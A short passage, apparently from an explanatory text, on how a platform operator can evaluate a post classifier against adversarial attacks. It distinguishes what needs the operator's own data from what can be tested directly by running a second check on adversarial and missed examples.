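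The operator has to estimate from its own data what share of posters use the attack and how far their posts reach, because a test of the classifier alone doesn't measure either. It can directly measure whether another check fails on the same items as the classifier by running that check, in a test environment, on the 450 confirmed adversarial examples and the 100 false posts that the classifier missed without an attack.
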